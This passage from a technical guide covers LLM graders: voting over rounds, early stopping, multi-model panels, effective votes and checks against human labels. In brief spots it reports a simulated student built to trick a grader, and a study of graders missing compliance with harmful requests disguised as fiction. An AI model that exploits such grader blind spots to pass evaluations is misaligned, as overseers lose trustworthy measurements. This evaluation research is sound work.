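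In an early trial, the team changed only the number of rounds. Requiring three unanimous rounds instead of one cut the flags from three graders by about 40% on average. The cut would have been far larger if those flags had been mostly random, so the graders were probably repeating many of their mistakes. The final version of the grader that looks for incomplete answers raises a flag only after five failing rounds, yet all 20 of its flags were wrong on inspection.

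The precision figures probably make the new system look somewhat better than it is. The team tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases, and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Rohlfs and colleagues also warn against using the unanimity rule for live moderation, where a wrongly passed answer reaches a user straight away.

### How many rounds

Three to five rounds is a sensible starting point for a majority vote, as Peng and colleagues concluded from their tests on single checks. Results on other tasks are similar. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a grader decided whether a transcript meant the same as the reference. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.854 with one round to 0.863 with three, but was lower with five.

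The number of rounds should be odd, since an even number only adds the possibility of a tie. This doesn't apply to unanimity rules, where two or four rounds work fine. Far larger numbers are hard to justify, since even the 11 trials in Yagubyan's study only bring a vote closer to the grader's own long-run verdict.

### Stopping early

A best-of-three vote needs a third round only if the first two differ. If each round returns yes with probability q, the expected number of calls is 2 + 2q(1 − q). A best-of-five vote ends once one side has three votes.

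| Chance of the more common verdict in one round | Calls for best of three | Calls for best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 4.13 |
| 70% | 2.42 | 3.89 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 2.02 | 3.03 |

Stopping a vote as soon as one verdict has a majority gives the same result as running every round. For the blue-sky task, a program counts the words and the grader decides three checks. If the first two rounds disagree on a check 10% of the time, a best-of-three vote on each check takes 6.3 calls per response on average instead of nine.

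When there are more than two labels, the general rule in *EMS* (2026) is to stop once the leader's margin over the runner-up is larger than the number of rounds left, because the remaining votes can't change the winner. If five rounds are planned and the first three return MATCH, MATCH and PARTIAL, the margin is one and two rounds are left, so voting continues.

Unanimity rules save even more calls, because grading stops as soon as one round passes the response. With the rates in the threshold example and a limit of three rounds, an acceptable response needs 1 + 0.1 + 0.1² = 1.11 calls on average, and a bad one needs 2.44. Since nearly all responses are acceptable, allowing three rounds takes only slightly more calls on average than one round. MagicSchool's average was also close to one call per test case.

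Some rules stop the voting before the outcome is certain. *BARS* (2026) describes several, including one that stops once a set number of consecutive answers agree. Its own method can also end without a winner, which suits an evaluator who would rather send a close case to a person than settle it by a single vote.

Early stopping requires running the rounds one after another, which takes longer than running them all at once. The recorded votes also make the grader look more consistent than it is, because voting may stop at two to zero on a response that would have split two to one. To keep measuring the flip rate, an evaluator can run every planned round on a random sample of responses.

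### Extra rounds for unsteady items

Another way to save calls is to give more rounds to the responses whose grades vary most. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, developed a method that does this for numerical scores. It scores every response a few times, then gives each further call to the response with the highest ratio of score variance to calls so far. A response whose scores have four times the variance of another's ends up with about four times as many calls. On real scoring data, the method reached the same worst-case error as the closest usable alternatives with almost half the calls.

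"Error" here means the distance from the grader's own long-run average, which the method treats as the true score. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested a similar idea against known answers, with a less encouraging result. Their grader scored four responses to each of 1,753 questions from 1 to 10, and was right if the best response got the highest score. GPT-5.4 with extra calls for high-variance responses was right on 74.9% of a small test sample. Eight rounds of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini cost less and reached 79.2% on the full set.

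Score variance was a poor guide to mistakes. Given one right and one wrong judgment, choosing the one with the higher variance would identify the wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A grader that repeats the same wrong score shows no variance, so it gets no extra rounds.

For yes-or-no checks, an early-stopping vote runs a third round only on items where the first two votes disagree. Adding many more rounds for those items is rarely worthwhile, because if the grader is undecided, with q near one half, the next ten rounds will probably be split too.

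### Fresh contexts and unreadable replies

Each round has to start without the earlier verdicts, or the later votes will partly repeat the first. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by adding a random earlier score, always below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, to the prompt. Seven of the eight models, all now older, gave lower ratings as a result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 points. On company data with human labels, showing the grader a wrong earlier label changed 10.18% of its correct judgments to that label. In a separate test on scores, telling the grader to disregard the earlier score didn't remove the effect.

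The evaluator also needs a rule for replies that contain no readable verdict. A retry fixes most of them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) made 129,770 requests to five models, and only 27 replies were unreadable after at most one retry. They requested a fixed output structure but found that one provider's batch service did not enforce it. Checking a sample of replies before a large run can catch this problem.

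Missing votes can change the result if the voting rule doesn't handle them well. In the data from Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the graders' verdicts were missing or didn't match the feedback they were supposed to judge. After the data was repaired, the majority rule's largest error fell from 14.8 points to 4.8, while the four-vote rule's hardly changed. The wording of a rule also matters. "Fail if at least four of 14 reject" and "pass if at least 11 of 14 accept" are equivalent when no votes are missing, but otherwise the first counts missing votes as acceptances and the second counts them as rejections.

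Under MagicSchool's rule, if an unreadable reply counted as "not a fail", it would clear the response at once. The safest course is to retry up to two times, then record "no verdict" and have a person look at the response. But retries may favor some verdicts over others. Some of the replies Grayzel had to request again were unreadable because the model reached its output limit while still reasoning, which probably happens more often on difficult proofs.

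### Ties and averages

An odd number of rounds prevents ties on a yes-or-no check, but ties can still occur with three or more labels or when two responses get the same score. The evaluator can record the tie as the result, ask a person to decide, or choose the answer that would do less harm if wrong. A different model can also cast the deciding vote, as in the three-model majority of the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026).

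Averaging several scores breaks many ties. When Lail and Markham used one round of GPT-5.4, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie. Averaging the scores from eight rounds reduced this to 4.5%.

Averages also tend to agree with people better than votes do when the grade is a number. Yamauchi and colleagues had two older models score responses from 1 to 5 in five rounds and combined the scores in different ways. The table shows how well each method's results correlated with human scores.

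| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling off, one round | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five scores | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Median of five scores | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Average of five scores | 0.666 | 0.641 |

If the five scores are 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the most common score and the median are both 4, but the average is 4.4, which reflects the two 5s. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* likewise explains that whole-number scores often tie and so miss slight preferences. On one set of paired answers, comparing only the most likely scores produced ties in 17% of cases for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B.

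For a single yes-or-no check, averaging and voting give the same result if the average has to exceed one half. They can differ when the evaluator adds up the checks. Suppose a blue-sky response gets a yes on check 3 in one of three rounds and a yes on the other three checks in every round. Its score is 3 out of 4 with voting and 3.33 with averaging. Averaging is better for ranking many responses, but voting is better if check 3 is essential, because the response then needs a definite pass or fail.

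### More rounds, a stronger grader or a better check

The money for extra rounds could instead go toward a better grader or better instructions. Lail and Markham, of the evaluation company Composo AI, compared these options. Their improved instructions added one sentence about what matters for the type of question, for example that the reasoning in a math answer must be valid. All the models in the table now have successors.

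| Grader | Accuracy | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one round | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one round, added sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight rounds | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight rounds, added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight rounds | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight rounds, added sentence | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Eight rounds cost five times as much as one because the provider charged only once for reading the prompt. The first three rounds gave about 70% of the gain. The sentence added 3 points to a single round at almost no extra cost. A small model run eight times beat a large model run once at a similar price.

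These gains are much larger than the ones Peng and colleagues measured on single checks, partly because Lail and Markham counted every tie as wrong. If they had settled ties by coin flip and been right half the time, eight rounds of GPT-5.4 would have gained about 2 points instead of 9.8. They also turned off the models' reasoning, which might otherwise have provided some of the same improvement. An evaluator who grades yes-or-no checks with a reasoning model will probably gain less from extra rounds.

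Running a cheap grader several times can still be better value than running an expensive one once. Grayzel paid $0.32 for GPT-OSS-120B, $7.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and $32.45 for Claude Opus 4.7 to grade a sample of 200 of the olympiad proofs. Each model agreed with the experts between 84% and 87.5% of the time. Three rounds of GPT-OSS-120B would have cost about a dollar. However, all three models had a reference solution, and without one a cheap grader may make systematic errors that only a stronger model would avoid.

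The company Hebbia, describing its own practice in *Evaluating AI Agents*, advises that a criterion on which graders often disagree "needs refinement, not more grading passes". Rewriting a criterion takes a few minutes once, while extra rounds cost money on every response. Rohlfs and colleagues likewise believe that rewritten rubrics improved MagicSchool's precision more than repeated rounds did.

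Rewriting a rubric can make graders agree more with each other without making them more accurate. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of a rubric that five graders disagreed about most, without showing it any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewritten summary rubric also made two of the graders, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, less consistent from one run to the next. An evaluator who rewrites part of a rubric should test the old and new versions on the same human-labeled responses, and keep the new one only if the grader then agrees better with the labels.

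## Voting with several different models

Extra rounds can't correct a mistake that one model makes almost every time, such as grader B's approval of the false claim about "the longest waves". A model from another company, trained on different data, might detect that the claim is backwards. If two models that detect the error join B in a panel (several different models that grade the same response), they outvote B and the response fails.

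Voting with several models works only if the models make their mistakes on different responses. Suppose three graders each judge seven of the same ten responses correctly. Their majority vote can be correct on six to ten of the responses, depending on how much their nine errors overlap.

| Where the errors fall | Responses the majority judges correctly |
|---|---|
| Nine responses each mislead one grader | 10 of 10 |
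| Three responses mislead all three graders | 7 of 10 |
| Four responses each mislead two graders, and one misleads a single grader | 6 of 10 |

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer. It assumes that they vote independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Adding two voters to an odd-sized jury then makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated rounds. If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time.

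Voters are independent if a mistake by one does not change the chance that the others are mistaken. Different models are unlikely to be independent, because some responses are hard for all of them to grade.

Verga and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to grading with their Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL). Panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. But Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average individual judge, and a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one.

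### Nine graders from seven families

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Three of the datasets test natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the grader decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the grader decides which of two answers is better.

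To estimate how well independent graders would perform, Kohli measured how often each model confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. A simulation then used those rates to draw each model's votes independently of the other models' votes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
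| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |

On the three inference datasets, the real panel scored 8 to 22 points below the simulated panel. The real panel never clearly beat its best member, and on SNLI it scored 6.5 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. The simulated panel is a very high standard because the simulation treats all items with similar human disagreement as equally hard for the models. The comparison with the best single grader doesn't depend on that assumption.

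The overlap in errors is clear in the MNLI results, where all nine graders were right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. Nine independent graders with the same average accuracy (67.5%) would all be right on about 30 items and would almost never all be wrong. Unanimity was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, and when all nine graders gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made hardly any difference. Asking the graders to reason before giving a verdict made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's MNLI accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each grader's estimated reliability didn't help much. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap to the simulated panel on one dataset and less on the others.

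### Counting effective votes

The number of effective votes measures how much information a panel of graders provides when their errors overlap. A grader's error on an item is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each grader is wrong with probability e, its error has variance v = e(1 − e). The average error of k independent graders has variance v/k, so it varies less as the panel grows.

Now let r be the average correlation between two graders' errors. Each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of graders adds rv/k² to the variance of the average, which becomes

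(v/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

An average over n independent graders would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Kohli's panel on MNLI, k = 9 and r = 0.391, so the panel has 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes.

| Correlation r | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | No limit |
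| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between graders. At r = 0.391, going from five graders to nine adds less than a quarter of an effective vote. Reducing r to 0.2 would add more than any number of extra graders.

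The number of effective votes measures only how much the graders' errors overlap, so it can't predict a panel's accuracy. A panel of weak graders with unrelated mistakes has many effective votes but may still do worse than one strong grader.

Different models seem to add more than repeated rounds. The MiniMax models in an earlier section had a correlation of about 0.7 between rounds, so three rounds equal 1.25 effective votes. Three different models at Kohli's correlation equal 1.68. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

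Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. In Kohli's MNLI data, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family left seven graders with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had.

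Doubtful labels can also make errors look related, because if the accepted label is wrong, every grader that answers correctly counts as mistaken on the same item. This may matter in MNLI, where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But even on those 179 items the panel had just 2.67 effective votes, so doubtful labels can't be the main reason the errors look related.

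### From nine models to 32

A much larger panel gives almost the same result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer items from the same three inference datasets. The panels had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, measured by whether each model was right or wrong.

They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel that splits the same way is a good match even though many of its votes are "wrong". By that standard, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. The researchers projected that adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most 4.0.

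Changing which models were on the panel helped more than adding models. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate individual graders and replaced at most two. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points on all four datasets and made its members' errors more diverse. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. A mediocre grader can therefore help a panel more than a strong one that makes the same mistakes as the other members. The gains are small, though, and an evaluator needs labeled items to find a good swap.

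### Evidence in favor of panels

Strong graders sometimes have different weaknesses. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on RuVerBench, the benchmark of single checks with carefully reviewed human labels. On average, the models' error sets overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. The researchers concluded that errors depended more on each model's tendencies than on how hard the check was.

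That is less overlap than in Kohli's data, but more than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two models share as a percentage of all the errors either one made, independent mistakes at these models' error rates would overlap by about 4% on reports and 7% on coding. The observed figures would then correspond to correlations of roughly 0.22 and 0.24, giving a panel of three about two effective votes. Peng and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of such a panel.

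Panels of models have beaten their best member at marking German law exams. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) compared 27 models with expert examiners on 87 student answers, using the German scale from 0 to 18 points. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Panels exceeded their best member's kappa by up to 0.15, a large gain, and panels of open models came closer to the strongest proprietary grader. However, the answers came from only two cases, 71 from criminal law and 16 from public law.

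The same team now uses a panel in its own benchmark of legal essays, *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026). Three open models score each essay against a reference solution, and the median is the final score. The paper also cites evidence that human marks vary. When many examiners regraded the same law answers, the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points out of 18, so agreement with a single examiner is an imperfect test of any grader.

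Short factual answers are a third favorable case. In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B graded answers against references, and GPT-3.5 settled their disagreements. In all 16 combinations of question set and answering model in the paper's table, the panel agreed with the human majority better than any of its members did. Averaging the published figures gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for the panel and 0.84 for the best member in each combination. These models are old, and stronger ones may make fewer errors for a panel to correct.

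### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the benefit of a panel depends on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. On MNLI, Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, 4.5 points above its average member but only 0.2 above its best. An evaluator without labels can't tell which grader is best, so using a panel helps avoid relying on a poor one. With labels, the evaluator could have used the best model alone and paid for one grader instead of nine.

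The panels in *GradeLegal* and *DAFE* beat their best members, however, so the task must matter too. Numerical marks have an advantage over yes-or-no checks because errors in opposite directions can cancel, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no check can't. For example, if an answer deserves 10 points and two graders give it 8 and 12, their average is right.

A reference answer may also make a panel more useful. It can remove mistakes caused by a shared gap in knowledge, so that more of the remaining mistakes are specific to individual models. In *GradeLegal*, panels of open models gained most when the prompt included both a sample solution and a grading rubric. In *DAFE*, Mistral 7B sometimes ignored the reference and gave a made-up reason for its verdict, while GPT-3.5 tended to reject correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. A third model can often correct either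 kind of mistake.

But giving graders a reference answer doesn't guarantee that voting will improve accuracy. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small open models the question, the reference and a student model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Each setup covered 64,824 judgments on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best single grader, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then tried all ten three-model panels from the five best graders, and accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%. The best panel beat Phi-4 by only 0.06 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and used roughly three times the computation.

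Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the top models making the same mistakes. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the verdicts treated as correct came from a program that could misread an unusually formatted answer.

A grader with a very different design can still make the same errors as ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* included Jev, the model that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning, among its graders. On 84 items where Jev was confident and wrong, three ordinary language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. But in the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on most of these items, so Jev's answer may often have been defensible. No panel in the study was significantly more accurate than its best member.

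### Agreement as a guide to difficult cases

A panel that adds little accuracy can still show which verdicts need another look. To build RUBRICEVAL, the benchmark of easy and hard checks from an earlier section, Pan and colleagues compared several ways of combining graders. They had four models grade 506 items taken from cases where models had disagreed. People had labeled half of the items yes and half no.

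| Items and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four graders agree | 96.6% |
| Graders disagree: majority vote | 69.5% |
| Graders disagree: best single model (o3) | 79.9% |
| Graders disagree: arbitration over written reasons | 85.4% |

Majority voting did worst on the disputed items because weaker graders could outvote the strongest one. For arbitration, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four graders' reasons and each gave its own verdict. A label counted only if both agreed. The two models could therefore reject a popular verdict if its justification was poor.

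Some of the improvement probably comes from the researchers discarding items from their benchmark when the two reviewers disagreed. An evaluator who has to grade every response would need a person or another rule for those items, and should expect lower accuracy if a model decides them.

Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable here than in Kohli's test, so an evaluator should have people check a sample before accepting them all.

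### Calling a third model only on disagreement

The design in *DAFE*, also known as CLEV, saves calls by using the third model only as a tie-breaker. It works in three steps:

1. Two inexpensive models grade the response independently.
2. If they agree, their verdict stands.
3. If they disagree, a third model grades the response, without seeing their verdicts, and the majority wins.

Calling the third model only when the first two disagree gives the same pass-or-fail grades as having all three vote every time, as with early stopping for repeated rounds. Badshah and Sajjad found disagreement rates as high as 20.3% on trivia questions and 44.3% on questions about recent events. At those rates, this method would take about 2.20 and 2.44 calls per response instead of three. The third model can be the most expensive, since it grades only a minority of the responses.

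The third model judges only the responses on which the first two disagree, so it cannot correct a mistake they share. Suppose the first two are each right on 85 of 100 responses, and that they are both right on 78, both wrong on 8 and divided on 14. If the third model judges ten of the 14 correctly, the final accuracy is 88%. Even a perfect third model would raise it only to 92%, because the eight shared errors would remain.

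Choosing the first two graders therefore matters as much as choosing the tie-breaker. Two models that rarely disagree save the most calls to the third model, but they may agree because they make the same mistakes. To find these shared mistakes, an evaluator can send the third model a random sample of the responses on which the first two agree.

A related design starts with one cheap grader and passes its uncertain verdicts to a stronger model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev as the first grader. The combination beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct labels to choose the cutoff for "uncertain". It was much better at saving money, matching the most accurate ordinary language model on seven of nine datasets for less than half of that model's cost.

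### Letting graders debate

Graders can also discuss a response before they vote. Laddha and colleagues tested a procedure called Reflect-Critique-Refine. Three graders first give independent verdicts, then criticize one another's reasoning and revise their own verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagree after the fifth round, the majority decides.

| Debate | Accuracy after debate | Strongest member alone |
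|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
| Best debate between different models | 84.52% | 87.81% |

Every debate did worse than its strongest member alone. The researchers suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the graders little to discuss, so a confident but wrong grader can persuade one that was right. This fits the earlier finding that graders move toward a previous score when the prompt includes one.

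In RUBRICEVAL, by contrast, arbitration improved accuracy even though the arbitrators also read other models' reasoning. The arbitrators were strong reasoning models that only had to decide the case, whereas the debaters were small models that repeatedly revised their own verdicts. The debate results cover only one procedure, and discussion may be more useful for open-ended judgments. For pass-or-fail grading, it is safer to collect votes independently and have a stronger model review only the disputed cases.

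## Checking the grader against people and reporting scores

A grader can return the same verdict in every round and agree with other graders, and still be wrong. An evaluator needs people's verdicts on a sample of responses to find out how often the grader is right. The evaluator can also use this sample to correct the published scores and estimate their uncertainty.

### Labeling a sample

1. Draw responses at random from every model in the evaluation.
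2. Have at least two qualified people label each response independently, using the same reference answer, checks and passing rule as the grader. Hide the model's name and the grader's verdict from them.
3. Measure how often the people agree before they discuss their disagreements. If they read a check differently, reword it and label the affected responses again.
4. Run the grader exactly as in the real evaluation, with the same prompt, rounds and threshold. Use responses that played no part in writing the prompt or the checks.
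5. Count false passes and false fails separately, for each model and each type of item.

When bad responses are rare, evaluators may label mainly the responses that the grader failed, which distorts the error rates. The grader in the earlier table of 100 blue-sky explanations failed 14 responses, ten of them bad, and passed 86, ten of them also bad. Suppose people label all 14 fails and a random 14 of the passes. On average, they will find about 11.6 bad responses, ten of which the grader caught, so the grader will seem to catch 86% of bad responses when it catches only 50%. An evaluator who samples this way has to weight the results to match the original proportions of passes and fails.

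Disagreements between human graders can expose an unclear passing rule. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam in which students type answers to an AI interviewer and a second model grades the conversation. Challen and Zilles independently graded ten conversations on a four-level scale and agreed exactly on six. On one conversation they were two levels apart, partly because they disagreed about whether to average the grades for its parts or follow the stated policy of using the weakest part. Combining the parts in the same way halved their disagreement.

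Counting errors separately for each type of item matters because a bias may affect only some items. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each known bias as an error in the judge's confidence within a group, such as pairs of answers that differ greatly in length. An evaluator could compare error rates for long and short responses, or for responses from the grader's own model family and from others.

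Each group needs enough labels. If a grader catches half of 20 bad responses, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 22 percentage points. With 100 bad responses, it is about 10 points.

### People's agreement as the yardstick

A grader's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models, most of them now outdated, score 1,994 answers against reference answers. Three trained annotators also scored each answer, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.801.

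The researchers first looked for graders whose scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the annotators' average, and 36 of the 54 did. But correlation ignores a constant bias, such as scoring every essay one point too low, so they also calculated kappa between each grader and each annotator. Only 27 graders agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Four of the 27 agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with each other, which could mean that those graders are more reliable or that they simplify difficult judgments.

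Kappa also falls when nearly every verdict is the same, as the earlier example with 1,000 responses showed. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had pairs of open models check 105 chains of reasoning that an earlier system had already accepted. The models accepted roughly 89% to 94% of the chains, and the kappas between paired models were 0.038 and −0.005. With so few rejections, neither the low kappas nor the high acceptance rates show whether the graders were right.

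### A close average with large individual errors

On long answers, people may disagree so much that the grader's average is more informative than its individual scores. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, now an older model, on German law cases. They chose 45 solutions, three for each of 15 cases: one by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by a model. Three reviewers scored each solution out of 100 without knowing where it came from.

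| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Grader's average score compared with the reviewers' | 0.01 points lower |
| Grader's typical distance from the reviewers' average on one solution | 10.8 points |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest of three reviews | 23.9 points |
| Correlation between the grader and the reviewers' average | 0.76 |
| The same correlation on model-written solutions | 0.64 |

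The nearly identical averages show that the grader was neither harsher nor more lenient than the reviewers overall. They are weak evidence of its accuracy on any one solution, since errors in opposite directions cancel. The reviewers agreed with each other no more closely than the grader agreed with them. A gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest of three scores means two reviewers differed by about 16 points on average.

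The lower correlation on model-written solutions is the more serious problem, because a benchmark ranks models. Nagl and colleagues also formally tested whether a grader can replace a reviewer by comparing how closely each matches a human standard. GPT-5.4 mini passed against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but against none on model-written ones. All six graders they tested did worse on the model-written solutions.

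With only 15 model-written solutions, or about nine per reviewer, the test could easily have missed a real match. The result on human-written solutions is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 15% to 95% of reviewers. But the drop is still a good reason to draw the sample from the models being graded, because an evaluator who had validated this grader only on students' work would have been too confident in it.

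### Control answers

The evaluator can also write responses whose correct verdict is known in advance. These controls need no labeling, so the evaluator can run them again whenever the prompt or the grading model changes. For the blue-sky task, a set might look like this:

| Control | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | Pass | A check demands too much |
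| The reference for another question, such as why leaves change color | Fail | The grader rewards good writing on any topic |
| An empty answer | Fail | The software counts a missing answer as a pass |
| "You asked why the sky is blue. The sky is blue, and there is a reason for it." | Fail | Repeating the question earns credit |
| The short, dull, correct response | Pass | The grader penalizes brevity |
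| The lively response about "the longest waves" | Fail | The grader overlooks a fluent mistake |

The first four controls catch gross failures. For each of the 81 cases in *GPBAM*, Al Zubaer and colleagues gave their panel of three graders the reference solution, another case's reference solution, and a copy of the facts. The panel scored these 100, 0 and 0 every time. The researchers call these the easy case, because a grader that has the reference can recognize a solution to a different case without any legal judgment. The same three graders disagreed considerably about real answers, giving Claude Opus 5's essays average scores of 70, 90 and 74.

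Harder controls test whether a grader rewards quality or style by using answers in which the two conflict. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) published their predictions in advance, then tested three models as judges of AI agents' explanations for simulated investment decisions. They added 50 long, confident, wrong explanations and 50 short, correct ones to 1,000 ordinary explanations. The short, correct explanations scored 2.81 points lower than the ordinary ones on a five-point scale. The rubric may be partly responsible, since an explanation of at most 60 tokens has little room to address every criterion. Either way, an agent that learned to explain itself concisely would lose most of its score.

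The same study shows why agreement should be measured for each criterion. The judges' overall scores had an average weighted kappa of 0.72, but for awareness of constraints it was only 0.20. Chang and colleagues had decided beforehand not to publish rankings on any criterion with a kappa below 0.4.

Passing every control doesn't mean the grader is ready, because the controls cover only the failures someone thought of. Challen and Zilles tested their exam on 11 simulated students, including one that made up facts and one that tried to trick the grader. The exam was about an invented scientific procedure, so the models playing weak students couldn't know the answers. After revisions, the system passed all 619 automated checks.

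A review of the real exams after the semester found that the system had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model that read each finished conversation gave it to two. The original model agreed much more closely with the stricter grades when it also read whole conversations, so the way of grading seems to have caused most of the difference. Grading turn by turn, the system had often credited students with ideas that came from the interviewer. A simulated student added after the review knows everything but reveals only one fact per question. It should have earned the second-highest grade at most, but the system gave it the top grade. Each failure that people find in real responses can become a new control in this way.

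### When one class disappears

A grader can have high overall agreement and still never recognize the most important outcome. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) studied tests of whether a model gives harmful information when a user disguises the request. Eight graders sorted the same 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B into four classes. The standard for comparison was the majority vote from three rounds of grading by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

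| Class | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 644 | 720 |
| Evaded the request | 121 | 180 |
| Complied | 128 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 7 | 0 |

Llama agreed with Gemini on 78.0% of the responses but found no cases of compliance. An evaluator who relied on it would have reported that the disguised requests never worked. The agreement looks high because most responses were refusals. A grader that labeled every response "refused" would have agreed with Gemini on 71.6% of them.

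Two other small graders, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree, putting most of the compliant responses in the "evaded" class. Bin Safi suggests that the instructions were partly responsible, because they mentioned fiction, role-play and disclaimers as signs of evasion, and many of the disguised requests asked for harmful information inside a story. A small model that answers with a single word may classify a response by its fictional framing rather than its contents. The study didn't test this explanation by changing the prompt.

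Voting did not fix the problem. When Bin Safi took a majority of three rounds from each small grader, the number of responses labeled compliant changed by at most three out of 900. The graders repeated the mistake in most rounds, as grader B did in the blue-sky example.

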